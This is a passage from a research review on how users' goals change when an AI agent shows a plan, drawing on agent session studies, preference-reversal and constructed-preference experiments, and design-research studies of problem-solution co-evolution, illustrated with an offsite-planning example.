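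The researchers labeled each requirement in the conversations as new, a follow-up, a repetition or a change to an earlier one. Participants made 0.6 changes per task with the planning agent and 0.4 without it, or about 6.5 percent and 5 percent of all the requirements they expressed. That is roughly 14 changes against 10 across the whole study, so the difference is not evidence that plans make people change their minds. A "change" could also be a corrected slip, and the coders agreed less about these four labels than about where a requirement had come from.

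The timing differed much more. With the agent that edited straight away, people expressed 3.1 requirements per task after seeing its edits. With the planning agent, they expressed 1.3 after seeing its edits and another 4.1 in answer to its questions. They expressed only 0.7 per task after seeing the plan, and 14 of the 24 participants accepted the first plan unchanged. One explanation is that the agent asked its questions before it wrote the plan, so people had already settled most of what was open. A count that starts when the plan appears would miss the requirements they gave in those answers.

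### What prompts a new request

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) try to recover the reasons behind users' requests from recorded sessions so that they can test new agents on old conversations. Resending the user's messages doesn't work, because a new agent may not make the mistake the user was complaining about. Instead, language models read the session and build an "intent model", which lists what the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying each request and the conditions under which the user raised it.

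A condition may be that another piece of work is finished, that something has happened, such as a failed test, or that the user has learned something from the agent. An intent can also have conditions for being dropped, such as a new fact that leads the user to switch approaches. For the offsite, "two days in Lisbon" might have the condition "drop if flights take more than half the budget", and "one day near the office" would stay blocked until then. After every turn, the simulated user checks which conditions now hold and replies accordingly. If the agent found much cheaper flights, the simulated manager would stick with Lisbon.

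This is a better record of a changed goal than a label like "correction", because it links the change to what the user saw. It is still an inference from one conversation. The real manager gave no reason for the reply, so a model's explanation based on the fares would be a guess.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 sessions. A language model rated how closely the simulated replies resembled the real ones and gave them 53.2 out of 100, slightly above the 51.3 it gave a rival simulator that had access to the user's actual later messages. The researchers then replayed each session with two agents, one that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and one that avoided them. They scored each agent on how much of the work it completed and how many user messages it needed. The agent that avoided the actions scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, which suggests that the simulated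 users respond to what an agent does.

They also compared five models on 58 of the tasks. In 23 of these, or 40 percent, the user had at least one "reactive" intent, meaning a request prompted only by something that happened during the work. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the tasks without such requests and fourth on the tasks with them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from fourth to first. With so few tasks, and one run of each, the exact order may not hold up, but the results suggest that an agent can do well when instructions are complete and less well when requests come up later.

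The 40 percent is not a base rate for changed goals, because the researchers only used sessions in which the user had objected to something, and a reactive request can add to a goal without replacing it. Replays can't measure this rate either. The simulated users ask only for things that the real users asked for, so they miss any new ideas that a new agent's plan would have given the real users.

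### Comparing the figures

The results differ in what they count and in what they divide by:

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interruptions to change requirements | about 0.45% of experienced users' turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Users whose main pattern is changing the goal | 4.6% or 8.0% of sessions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Revised requirements | about 5% or 6.5% of requirements |
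| Kim and colleagues | Tasks with a request prompted by events | 40% of selected tasks |

We can roughly compare the top two rows by converting the per-turn rate to a per-session rate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. At 0.45 percent per turn, just under 2 percent of such sessions would include an interruption to change the requirements. The share of mind changers in SWE-chat is three or four times that. We would expect this gap if people mostly change their minds between turns, but longer sessions, different users or labelling errors could also produce it.

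Results differ even for simpler counts. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their dataset of Claude Code sessions, where the agent asked in about 3 percent of turns and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Since two datasets from the same product differ on this, we shouldn't expect to learn much from comparing why users interrupt.

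Rates per session can also understate how often users change their goals, because a change can't show up in a session with only one user message. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, a 2026 analysis of 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools, found that 50.9 percent were of this kind. If 5 percent of all sessions in such a log contained a change, that would be about 10 percent of the sessions where one was possible. Rates per session also miss the change when a user looks at the result, decides they want something else and opens a new session, because neither session contains it.

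When a user reverses a decision, it may have been the agent's rather than their own. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it, so Claude made nearly a third of the decisions about what to do. A user who overrules one of these may be expressing a preference they already had or forming a new one, but in neither case have they changed a goal of their own.

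The same study treats pushback as one sign that a session has run into trouble, and corrections of the agent as one sign of the user's expertise. A user who keeps changing their mind could therefore be mistaken for an expert whose session is going badly. The study also defines success as the user accomplishing what they set out to do. That definition is a poor fit when the goal changes, as when a manager sets out to book two days in Lisbon and is delighted with one day somewhere local instead.

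## Do people know what they want before they see the options?

Suppose a manager asks for a two-day offsite in Lisbon and ends up delighted with one day somewhere local. The manager may have liked local offsites all along, or may have come to like them while reading the plan. Traditional economics allows only the first explanation because, like the model of assistance games, it assumes that people already know how they rank the options before they make a decision.

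Many psychologists and behavioural economists think that people often build their preferences while they are choosing or being asked, and call these constructed preferences. Slovic (1995) reviewed the early evidence in *The Construction of Preference* and applied the idea to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgery.

### Two bets in a casino

The best-known experiment took place on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair was:

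- **Safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

On average, the two bets pay the same:

Safer bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips

Long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

Each person first chose whether they would rather play a safer bet or a long shot, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent still priced the long shot higher. Psychologists call this mismatch between choice and price a preference reversal.

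People can lose money when the prices they put on bets conflict with their choices between them. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 14 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather play the safer bet. An experimenter sells them the long shot for 14, lets them swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. They have lost 6 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle. According to Slovic, some participants stuck to their answers and did lose money this way.

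The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the experiment. The reversals persisted even when they added incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. Another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of each participant, which made reversals somewhat less common but didn't eliminate them.

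### When two ways of asking disagree

The casino result conflicts with procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same ranking. Measurements of weight follow a similar rule, since a stone that outweighs another on a pan balance will also show the higher reading on a scale.

A preference reversal might have another cause, however. People's choices could be intransitive, meaning that they go round in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. To separate the two explanations, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman wrote the reversal as

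H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H)

H is the bet with the high chance of winning and L the long shot. The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and C is the price the person puts on a bet. If procedure invariance holds, each bet is worth exactly its price to that person (written ~), so that

C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) > C(H)

This is circular, because the smaller sum of money is both better and worse than the larger one. So a reversal means that the person's preferences are intransitive, that invariance has failed, or both.

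The researchers then added a sum of cash between the two prices and asked people to choose between it and each bet. Suppose the person who priced the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14 was offered 10 chips. If they preferred the 10 chips to the long shot, their price of 14 was too high compared with their choices. If they preferred the safer bet to the 10 chips, their price of 8 was too low. Their choices are circular only if they preferred the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safer bet.

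Between 40 and 50 percent of responses were reversals. Only 10 percent of the reversals were intransitive, and the rest violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. So people's choices were mostly consistent with one another and conflicted mainly with the prices they gave.

The likely reason is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money in a bet, while choosing draws more attention to the odds. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

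A similar gap appears without any gambling. In a question about road safety, 67 percent of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they fill in a missing figure.

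An agent's user similarly answers one question when making a request and another when previewing the plan. A manager might first name a sum by typing "9,000 euros", then have to accept or reject the plan as a package. These experiments didn't involve agents, but they suggest that the two answers could conflict even if the plan contained no surprises.

### Seeing one plan or several

The number of options in the preview matters too. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, compared people's preferences when they see options side by side with their preferences when they see each one alone. In one experiment, students said what they would pay for two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 and had a rating of 0.01 percent. All the students learned that lower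 distortion means better sound. Some also learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002 percent (best) to 0.012 percent (worst).

| How students saw them | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Side by side, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One at a time, with the range | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw only one machine had little idea whether 0.01 percent was good, so they went by the number of discs. Students who saw both machines could tell which one sounded better. With the range, students could judge the sound quality of a single machine, and the reversal disappeared.

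Under what Hsee and colleagues call the evaluability hypothesis, some attributes are easy to judge alone, such as whether a second-hand dictionary has a torn cover, while others need a comparison, such as whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People can understand a number and still not know whether it is good. A traveller, for example, knows what 50 dollars is but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

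The 400-euro fare in the offsite plan is hard to judge on its own, unless the manager flies to Lisbon often. The budget makes it easier, because twelve fares come to more than half of the 9,000 euros. Nothing in the request would help the manager judge a conference room of 45 square metres. If the agent showed two rooms, or added that rooms for twelve usually range from 30 to 60 square metres, the manager might start to care about room size, which they would otherwise have ignored.

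Seeing options together doesn't always show what people want more accurately than seeing them separately. The manager will attend only one offsite, so a difference that stood out on the screen may not matter on the day. Most real decisions also fall between these two extremes, because people remember earlier options. The manager probably judged the Lisbon plan partly against last year's offsite.

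### What comes to mind first

A person judging a single plan still has to find reasons to like or dislike it. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, suggest that people do this by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory, usually without noticing. They might first ask what is good about an option and then, when they run out of answers, what is bad about it. The order matters because recalling some answers temporarily makes competing ones harder to recall. Psychologists now usually call this account query theory.

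Weber and Johnson argue that people tend to look first for an option's merits when they have to pick one, and for its faults when they have to reject one. Someone selling a house starts with what is good about it, while a buyer may start with what is wrong with it. If this is right, users could reply differently to the same plan depending on whether they see a button marked "approve" or a box labelled "what should change?"

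The most direct evidence they cite is from Stephen Hoch, who asked people for reasons why they would and wouldn't buy a product, varying which they gave first. People came up with more reasons for whichever side came first, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would. But when Hoch put a gap between the reasons and the prediction, the first set no longer interfered with the second, and the second counted for more. A manager who replies to a plan at once may therefore give most weight to the first thing it brought to mind, but one who replies after lunch could give more weight to later thoughts.

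Weber and Johnson also support their account with priming experiments, in which a background detail affects people's behaviour without their noticing. In one, shoppers who had seen a web page with clouds in the background were more likely to choose a comfortable sofa over a cheap one. Many priming findings have since failed to replicate, so the evidence on recall is more reliable support for their account.

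Their point about money applies directly to plans that include prices. People can quickly say what a magazine or a flight costs, but they struggle to name something that costs 400 dollars. When people in their laboratory set prices for a mug, they said plenty about the mug and almost never mentioned what else they could do with the money. The manager is likewise unlikely to think of what 4,800 euros would buy other than flights. A preview that mentions an alternative gives the manager something to consider that they probably wouldn't have thought of.

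### Leaning towards an option

People also revalue the features of their options as they begin to favour one. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak call this a coherence shift in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They asked 80 students to rate job features, such as a short commute or a private office, and then to choose between two job offers. One firm, Splendor, offered the better commute and office, while the other, Bonnie's Best, offered the better salary and holidays. The researchers also placed one of the firms in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and most students chose the job in the lively area.

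The students then rated the same features again. They now liked the features of the job they had chosen more, and those of the other job less, although a lively neighbourhood does not affect how pleasant a private office is. In a second experiment, with another 80 students and no difference in location, the researchers took ratings before anyone had committed to a choice. The ratings of students who leaned towards Bonnie's Best had already shifted, but those of students who leaned towards Splendor had not shifted reliably. The evidence that ratings shift before the decision is therefore weaker than the evidence that they shift at all.

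If the manager replies, "No, one day, two was too long anyway", the remark about length may be a result of the decision rather than a reason for it. The fares could have put the manager off Lisbon, and the second day could then have seemed less attractive too.

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested how long these shifts last. In their first experiment, 28 students rated the features before they saw the same two job offers, when they chose between them, and a week later. On a scale built from ratings between −5 and +5, their average leaning towards the features of the job they chose rose from 0.41 to 0.95, then fell to 0.10, which was not significantly different from the first value.

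The students also rated how important each kind of feature was, from 0 to 8. Before the choice, they rated what would become the strong and weak points of their chosen job as equally important on average. When they decided, they rated the strong points 1.3 higher than the weak ones. A week later the gap had shrunk to 0.4, although they still rated the weak points almost a point lower than at the start.

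The second experiment shortened the delay. 82 students made two choices, one between the original jobs and one between jobs that differed in promotion, location, training and whether friends worked there. They rated the features again 10 minutes after the second choice and within 15 minutes of the first. On the second choice, the average leaning rose from 0.84 to 1.56, then fell to 1.01. On the first, it rose from 0.24 to 0.97 but fell only to 0.90. The students who chose Splendor had returned to about where they started, but the 63 percent who chose Bonnie's Best had not.

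Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this exception. They point out that the shift had disappeared after a week in the first experiment, so it does seem to fade, but it faded within 15 minutes in only three of the four groups. The jobs were also imaginary. A preference may last longer when the features are new to the person, as they are for a parent buying a first pushchair, or when the person keeps revisiting the decision.

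In both studies, coherence shifts strengthened leanings that people already had, and neither study found that they reversed anyone's preferences. The manager's move from two days to one is a reversal, so a coherence shift could have made the manager surer of it but probably didn't cause it. The shifts matter more for what an agent remembers. If it records how strongly the manager feels about venues just after approving a plan, that feeling may be gone by the following week.

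### The case for preferences that already exist

Some economists accept the experimental results but not the idea that people construct their preferences. Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove the casino effect, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice and a reason to care before their choices reveal them. In his account, first attempts at an unfamiliar task are unreliable, and experience removes the errors.

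Market experiments give the hypothesis some support. According to Slovic, Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated preference reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis on other departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. Those departures often persisted even after people had repeated, paid experience of the task, sometimes in a market.

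The successful market experiments can also be interpreted in two ways, because traders who lose money each time their answers conflict have a reason to make them agree, whether or not they had a preference to discover. Consistent answers don't show that each person would have reached the same preferences whichever version of the task they started with, which would be stronger evidence for Plott.

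Sugden reports that Kahneman objected to the form of the argument because he thought it a mistake to treat rational choices as needing no explanation and to use psychology only to explain errors. He compared this with the study of vision. People use blur as a cue to distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them judge correctly on a clear day. Similarly, an account of how the manager forms a preference has to explain the sensible replies as well as the strange ones.

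The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson proposed another alternative in 2008. He argued that people have inherent preferences, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike certain things, including things they haven't come across. Such a disposition can lie dormant until something brings it out. For example, a person may be disposed to love sailing without ever having been near a boat. Simonson accepted that people construct some preferences, but thought researchers had overstated the extent of this by concentrating on the effects of context.

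Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*. They argue that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience. They had 84 students choose between annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and pay for listening. Some students first practised on hard choices with real trade-offs, and others on easy ones, where the two noises were the same but one paid less. All the students then made 45 more choices and rated the noises.

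The students who had practised on hard choices contradicted their final ratings less often, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. In most groups, choices became more consistent with the final ratings as the session went on. However, the later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which weakens this as evidence of stability. The clearest difference was that students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones. An agent that offers one good plan beside two obviously worse ones might similarly leave users confident about trade-offs they have never faced.

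The three main views make different predictions about the manager's reply:

| View | Where "one day" came from | Same plan, presented differently | After many offsites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | The manager worked it out while reading | The reply could change | Replies may still depend on the presentation |
| Discovered | The manager already preferred it but had not recognised this | An inexperienced manager's reply could change | Replies settle on the same preference however the plans look |
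| Inherent | The plan brought out a lasting like or dislike | A strong like or dislike survives | The manager can say more of it in advance |

We can't tell which view is right from a single reply, because each allows the manager to be sincere and to have had no answer ready. The views might also all be right about different parts of the task. The manager could have a lasting dislike of airports, a preference about length that would settle with practice, and a preference about distance that depends on which options are shown.

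### A building code for preferences

If asking people about their preferences helps to create them, some ways of asking will do this better than others. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares asking to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking helps to build a set of values instead of uncovering an existing one. The paper therefore proposes a "building code", a list of faults that can occur when people construct preferences, with guidelines for avoiding them.

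One such fault is that people avoid trade-offs. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) describes two of the remedies in the code. One is swing weighting, which makes people consider how far each feature could vary. An agent might ask the manager to imagine the worst plausible offsite in every respect, with half a day in a dull room for 9,000 euros, and to say whether they would improve the length, the room or the cost first. The other remedy is to show people what their answers imply. The agent could tell the manager, "Your answers suggest that a second day is worth about 2,500 euros to you", and the manager could disagree.

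How much of this to do depends on the importance of the question, since the code calls for thought in proportion to it. It also depends on the agent's purpose. If the agent only has to predict whether the manager will approve a plan, it should ask its questions under the same conditions in which the manager will decide, including the biases, but if it is meant to help the manager decide well, it should try to remove them.

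Carenini and Poole warn that a system that saves users' time by asking only a few questions, then filling in the rest from similar people, may predict well but gives users less chance to construct their own preferences. Users may then not understand or accept the advice. An agent could thus propose the plan the manager would have chosen after careful thought, and the manager could reject it because they hadn't done that thinking. The suggested remedies are to explain the advice in enough detail to prompt some of the missing thought, or to keep the questions that contribute most to forming a preference, though Carenini and Poole left open how to identify those questions.

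Evidence that such methods work in practice is limited. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial with two managers of oyster habitats, who practised the methods before applying them to their own problem. Their answers did not appear to overweight the most important attribute. The trial shows that the approach is feasible, but two people are too few to show that it is reliable.

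### From the laboratory to a real plan

Laboratory choices differ from the choices people make when an agent previews its plan. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, point out that people in experiments often face unfamiliar options, and that the usual tests of rationality assume the context of a choice provides no useful information. An agent's preview may provide a good deal. If the agent has searched fifty venues and shows three that cost about 2,000 euros, a manager can reasonably infer that this is a normal price and adjust what they want. Their preference would then depend on the options shown, but it would not be irrational.

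Familiarity also varies between users. A developer who reviews several plans a day and soon finds out whether the code works gets some of the repetition and feedback that made people consistent in the market experiments, though not the penalties. A manager who organises one offsite a year gets very little repetition or feedback, so the manager's replies will probably depend more on how the agent presents the plan.

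People in the casino gave conflicting answers when they chose between bets and when they priced the same bets, but they didn't change their minds in between. The students who saw one CD changer never saw the other, so they couldn't have switched between them. Results like these are good evidence that people often have an unformed intent, meaning no settled view until someone asks. They are much weaker evidence that people drop a definite goal when they see a plan.

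The price of the flights would explain the move from two days in Lisbon to one day near the office more simply than any of the three mechanisms. The manager's objection to a venue forty minutes away is more likely to be a constructed preference. They had never said how near the venue had to be, and might have accepted the same vineyard if the agent had shown it beside another two hours away.

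## Why do goals change when designers see a draft?

Most experiments on constructed preferences compare answers to different questions, so they rarely show anyone dropping a goal. Design researchers have looked for this more directly by recording designers at work, often thinking aloud, and using the transcripts to find when the requirements changed and what the designer was looking at.

These studies repeatedly find that designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. Working out part of a solution changes how they see the problem, which leads them to a different solution. Researchers call this the co-evolution of problem and solution.

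### A school on a slope

The best-known account is Donald Schön's *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (1983), which follows a 20-minute review at an architecture school. A student called Petra is designing an elementary school for a sloping site. She has already merged six classrooms, which seemed too small to do much with, into three L-shaped ones. But she hasn't been able to fit the building to the contours of the land.

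Her teacher, Quist, sees the problem differently. He thinks the site is too irregular to give the building any order, so Petra should impose a geometry of her own and see what follows, knowing she can break it later. He lays tracing paper over her drawing and cuts the three classrooms into the slope like steps. The ground drops by at most 15 feet across them, so the levels can be five feet apart. Quist notices that five feet is about the height of the tallest child, so the spaces between levels could become nooks.

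Quist then draws a gallery behind the classrooms, suggests making it a kind of garden, and extends it so people can look down from it. Petra had thought of the gallery as just a way through the building. Quist now calls it "in a minor way" the major thing. When they discuss where the administration should go, he rejects one position because it would ruin the whole idea.

Schön calls each change to the drawing a move. A move usually has effects that the designer didn't intend, and when the designer notices them, the situation "talks back", in Schön's metaphor. If the designer likes an unintended effect, it becomes a reason to keep the move, and later moves have to preserve it. If the effects are bad, the designer may have to reframe the problem, as Quist did with the slope.

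Petra still wants an elementary school on that site, but her conditions for a good design have changed. She had no reason to protect the gallery until she saw what it could be, so this is an unformed intent that became definite rather than a goal she gave up.

In *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, Schön and Wiggins (1992) look more closely at Petra's earlier move. She drew the L-shapes to get larger classrooms, then saw that they also put first grade next to second, which she had "wanted to do educationally anyway", and that they created a space that felt like a home base. Putting the grades together sounds like an old wish that the drawing reminded her of, and the home base sounds like a new one. Schön and Wiggins suggest that she hadn't listed either at the start because she didn't know everything her move would affect, and couldn't have dealt with it all at once if she had.

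Schön chose this one episode to illustrate a theory, so it can't show how common such changes are. He also concedes that Quist's fluency may hide the repeated attempts by which designers usually learn.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) studied nine industrial designers from consultancies, with 5 to 20 years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. They could ask for information sheets, which covered materials, the client's views and a passenger survey, among other things.

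No two designers treated the brief in quite the same way, and they kept adjusting it as they worked. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was outside the assignment. He then realized that trains already had such a system in their toilets. When he learned that the toilets emptied straight onto the rails, he was shocked and took on the new goal of changing that too. He began designing a container that would suck in litter and compress it, and asked to discuss his interpretation of the brief with the railway.

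Another designer noticed after 20 minutes that the brief referred to a litter "system", so he expanded the task from designing the bin to getting the litter off the train. He later narrowed it again by keeping the existing method of emptying the bins. He also dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat because time was short.

The two designers changed their goals for different reasons. The first added a goal after learning a fact. The second corrected his reading of the brief, then gave something up because of the time it would take. A transcript showing only the changes would make the two cases look more alike than they were.

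Five design teachers rated these two concepts highest overall, at 6.6 and 7.0 out of 10. But all nine designers reinterpreted the brief, so these ratings can't be compared with those of a designer who didn't.

Dorst and Cross describe the process with a model that they adapted from Mary Lou Maher and colleagues:

P(t+1) → S(t+1) → S(t+2) → P(t+2)

P is the problem as the designer sees it, S is the set of solutions under consideration, and the numbers mark successive stages. In the main example, designers read in the information sheets that newspapers made up 40 percent of the contents of the bins, that cleaners disliked collecting them, and that the railway was considering recycling. The designers linked these facts, P(t+1), and thought of collecting newspapers separately, S(t+1). They developed this idea into a solution such as a rack attached to the bin, S(t+2), which gave them the new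 problem of how to keep newspapers out of the bin, P(t+2). An assistance game has no equivalent of this last step from a solution to a new problem.

All nine designers had the newspaper idea and reported it as original. All 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment had done the same. If an agent gives many managers the same few facts about an offsite, we should expect many of them to have the same second thoughts, even if those thoughts feel personal.

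Co-evolution also happens in teams. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a study of design teams at work, found regular episodes of it, often started by the team leader.

### Noticing what nobody meant to draw

Designers sometimes see a shape or a spatial relationship in a sketch that they didn't intend when they drew it. Suwa, Gero and Purcell tested whether these "unexpected discoveries" lead to new requirements (*Unexpected discoveries and S-invention of design requirements*, 2000). They analysed one practising architect's design session and found that, during about half of the process, discoveries prompted him to invent requirements and inventing a requirement tended to lead to further discoveries.

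*The Roles of Sketches in Early Conceptual Design Processes* (1998), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows when a designer is likely to notice such things. It uses data from an architect with more than 20 years of experience, who spent 45 minutes designing an art museum on seven sheets of tracing paper. He then watched a video of himself and reported what he had been thinking at each stroke. For example, he worked out that the building should be half the size of the car park, drew it by cutting the car park's rectangle in half, and got a long, thin building.

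The researchers divided his report into 250 segments and coded what he did in each, such as drawing, looking back at earlier marks, noticing a visual feature or thinking about how people would use a space. They then checked which actions rose and fell together. Noticing features rose and fell with looking back but not with drawing for 32 percent of the session, and with drawing but not with looking back for another 16 percent. Thoughts about use became frequent only after a period in which he mostly studied the layout.

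Each of the two papers covers one architect, possibly the same man. In the earlier paper, six of the 16 stretches of related activity were the shortest the method could detect, so the percentages are rough.

### Where requirements come from

Chakrabarti, Morgenstern and Knaab (2004), in *Identification and application of requirements and their impact on the design process*, counted requirements by source. Four mechanical designers, each with more than ten years in industry, worked on a swivelling mount for an optical device. Two started from scratch and two redesigned the results. On average, 46 percent of the requirements came up while the designers were working on their own proposals, 30 percent came from the written assignment, and 16 percent came from the designers' own ideas of what makes a good design.

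The 46 percent figure is easy to over-interpret, because many of these requirements were technical consequences of earlier choices. In one example, a designer moved a fastener to one side of a bracket, studied his sketch and realised that a slot would now have to be asymmetrical. The client presumably had no opinion about the slot and still wanted the same device. Most requirements of this sort would be details of an agent's plan, not part of the user's intent.

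The number of requirements designers discovered also depended on what they did with an existing design. One of the two redesigners came up with a new concept and identified about as many requirements while designing as the pair who had started from scratch. The other adapted the device he was given and identified few. Only one person took each approach, so this is at most weak evidence that a complete draft can discourage people from thinking further.

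### Several drafts or one

Researchers call a stronger version of this problem design fixation, in which seeing an example narrows what people then produce. The usual reference is Jansson and Smith's 1991 study. Designers can also fixate on their own first idea if they refine it repeatedly without trying others.

*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) tested one way to avoid this. Thirty-three people, none of them professional designers, created web advertisements for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, with the same amount of time and feedback. One group received feedback after each prototype. The other made three prototypes before receiving feedback on them, then made two more and received feedback on those.

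The second group's advertisements attracted more clicks and got higher ratings from the magazine's editors and from advertising professionals. The two most-clicked advertisements came from this group, and the two that nobody clicked on came from the first. Independent raters also judged the second group's prototypes more varied. In interviews, nearly half of the first group reacted negatively to the criticism, but nobody in the second did. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* found similar advantages in design success and exploration, though the participants seemed largely unaware of them.

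The experiment by Dow and colleagues suggests that people are less attached to a draft when it isn't their only one. It doesn't show that people who make several drafts change their goals more often, because the researchers kept the brief fixed and measured the quality and variety of the designs. The second group received its feedback both later and in batches, and either difference could have helped.

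They also cite a study by Tohidi and colleagues that is closer to an agent's preview, because people reacted to prototypes somebody else had made. Those who saw only one prototype held back harsh criticism, while those who saw several were more critical. The explanation was that people who saw only one worried about offending its designer. Users may worry less about offending an agent, in which case showing them more options would have less effect on how freely they object.

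### Features that stand in for something else

A draft can also change which features people care about by giving them information they had been trying to guess. MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007) tested this with paper towels in *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*. Shoppers want towels that absorb well, but absorbency is hard to judge in a shop, so they may look for quilting instead. MacDonald and colleagues call absorbency a crux attribute and quilting a sentinel attribute.

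They gave 217 people one of three online surveys, each with ten choices between towels. From the answers they estimated p, the share of choices that would go to quilted towels if every combination of features were on sale. They defined the importance of a feature with two versions, such as quilted and not quilted, as

I = (p − ½)² + ((1 − p) − ½)² = 2(p − ½)²

This is 0 if people are indifferent and 0.5 if everyone insists on the same version. Working p out from the published estimates gives:

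| Information about absorbency | Share for quilted towels (p) | Importance of quilting (I) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 0.38 |
| Average for every towel | 78.6% | 0.16 |
| Different for different towels | 71.5% | 0.09 |

The middle row is the surprising one. Those respondents couldn't choose a more absorbent towel, because every towel had the same rating, yet quilting mattered less than half as much to them as to people who knew nothing about absorbency. (The second and third surveys also gave ratings for strength and softness, which may have contributed.)

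The manager's two days in Lisbon could be a sentinel attribute too. Suppose the manager really wants the team to spend enough time together, and "two days" was an easy way to ask for that. A preview with a timetable might show that travel would leave them only seven hours together, while a single day near the office would give them eight. The manager could then drop the second day without caring any less about time together. This is still a change of intent, since the manager meant the request for two days, but it follows from a purpose that stayed the same.

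MacDonald and colleagues gave each survey to a different group of people, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. They also didn't calculate the uncertainty of the importance scores. Recycled paper, the other feature they thought might be a stand-in, didn't fit the pattern.

### Reading a draft instead of making one

Unlike a designer, an agent's user reads a draft without having made it. The museum architect's results are mildly encouraging for such users, because he spent twice as much of the session noticing features while looking back at his marks as he did while drawing. But he had made the marks himself, knew what he had meant by them and continued for 45 minutes. Many users skim a plan and approve it, so they may stop before they reach the kind of thinking that came late in his session.

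Petra is a closer match for an agent's user, since she watches Quist draw in the review. She agrees that the new shape makes more sense, worries about how people will get through the library, and sees that moving the administration could solve her problem with access to the gym. But she had already spent several weeks on the same design, so she had plenty to compare his drawing with. A manager who typed one sentence to an agent has done much less work on the problem beforehand.

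The second difference is that professional briefs leave a lot open. A request to plan an offsite does too, but a request to rename 200 files or pay an invoice doesn't. The mechanical designers' assignment was fairly specific, and many of the requirements they discovered concerned how to build the device. When a delegated task is equally specific, we should expect users who see a preview to discover details more often than new goals.

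Users have more freedom than designers to change the goal. The designer who wanted to change the train's toilets had to ask the railway, because it was the railway's project. The manager is the client and can change the goal just by telling the agent. The agent is in the designer's position, so if it finds a better problem to solve, it should suggest it to the user rather than solve it without asking.

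The findings that depend on information should carry over best to an agent's plan. The designer's new goal for the train came from a fact about toilets, not from his sketch, and a preview can supply facts just as well. Effects that appear only when parts are combined should carry over too. Quist's nooks depended on both the slope and the classrooms, much as the hours lost to travel become obvious only when the flights and the programme are in the same timetable. Unexpected discoveries in sketches are less likely to carry over to a list of steps, which has no shapes to notice, but they could occur with a floor plan or a mockup.

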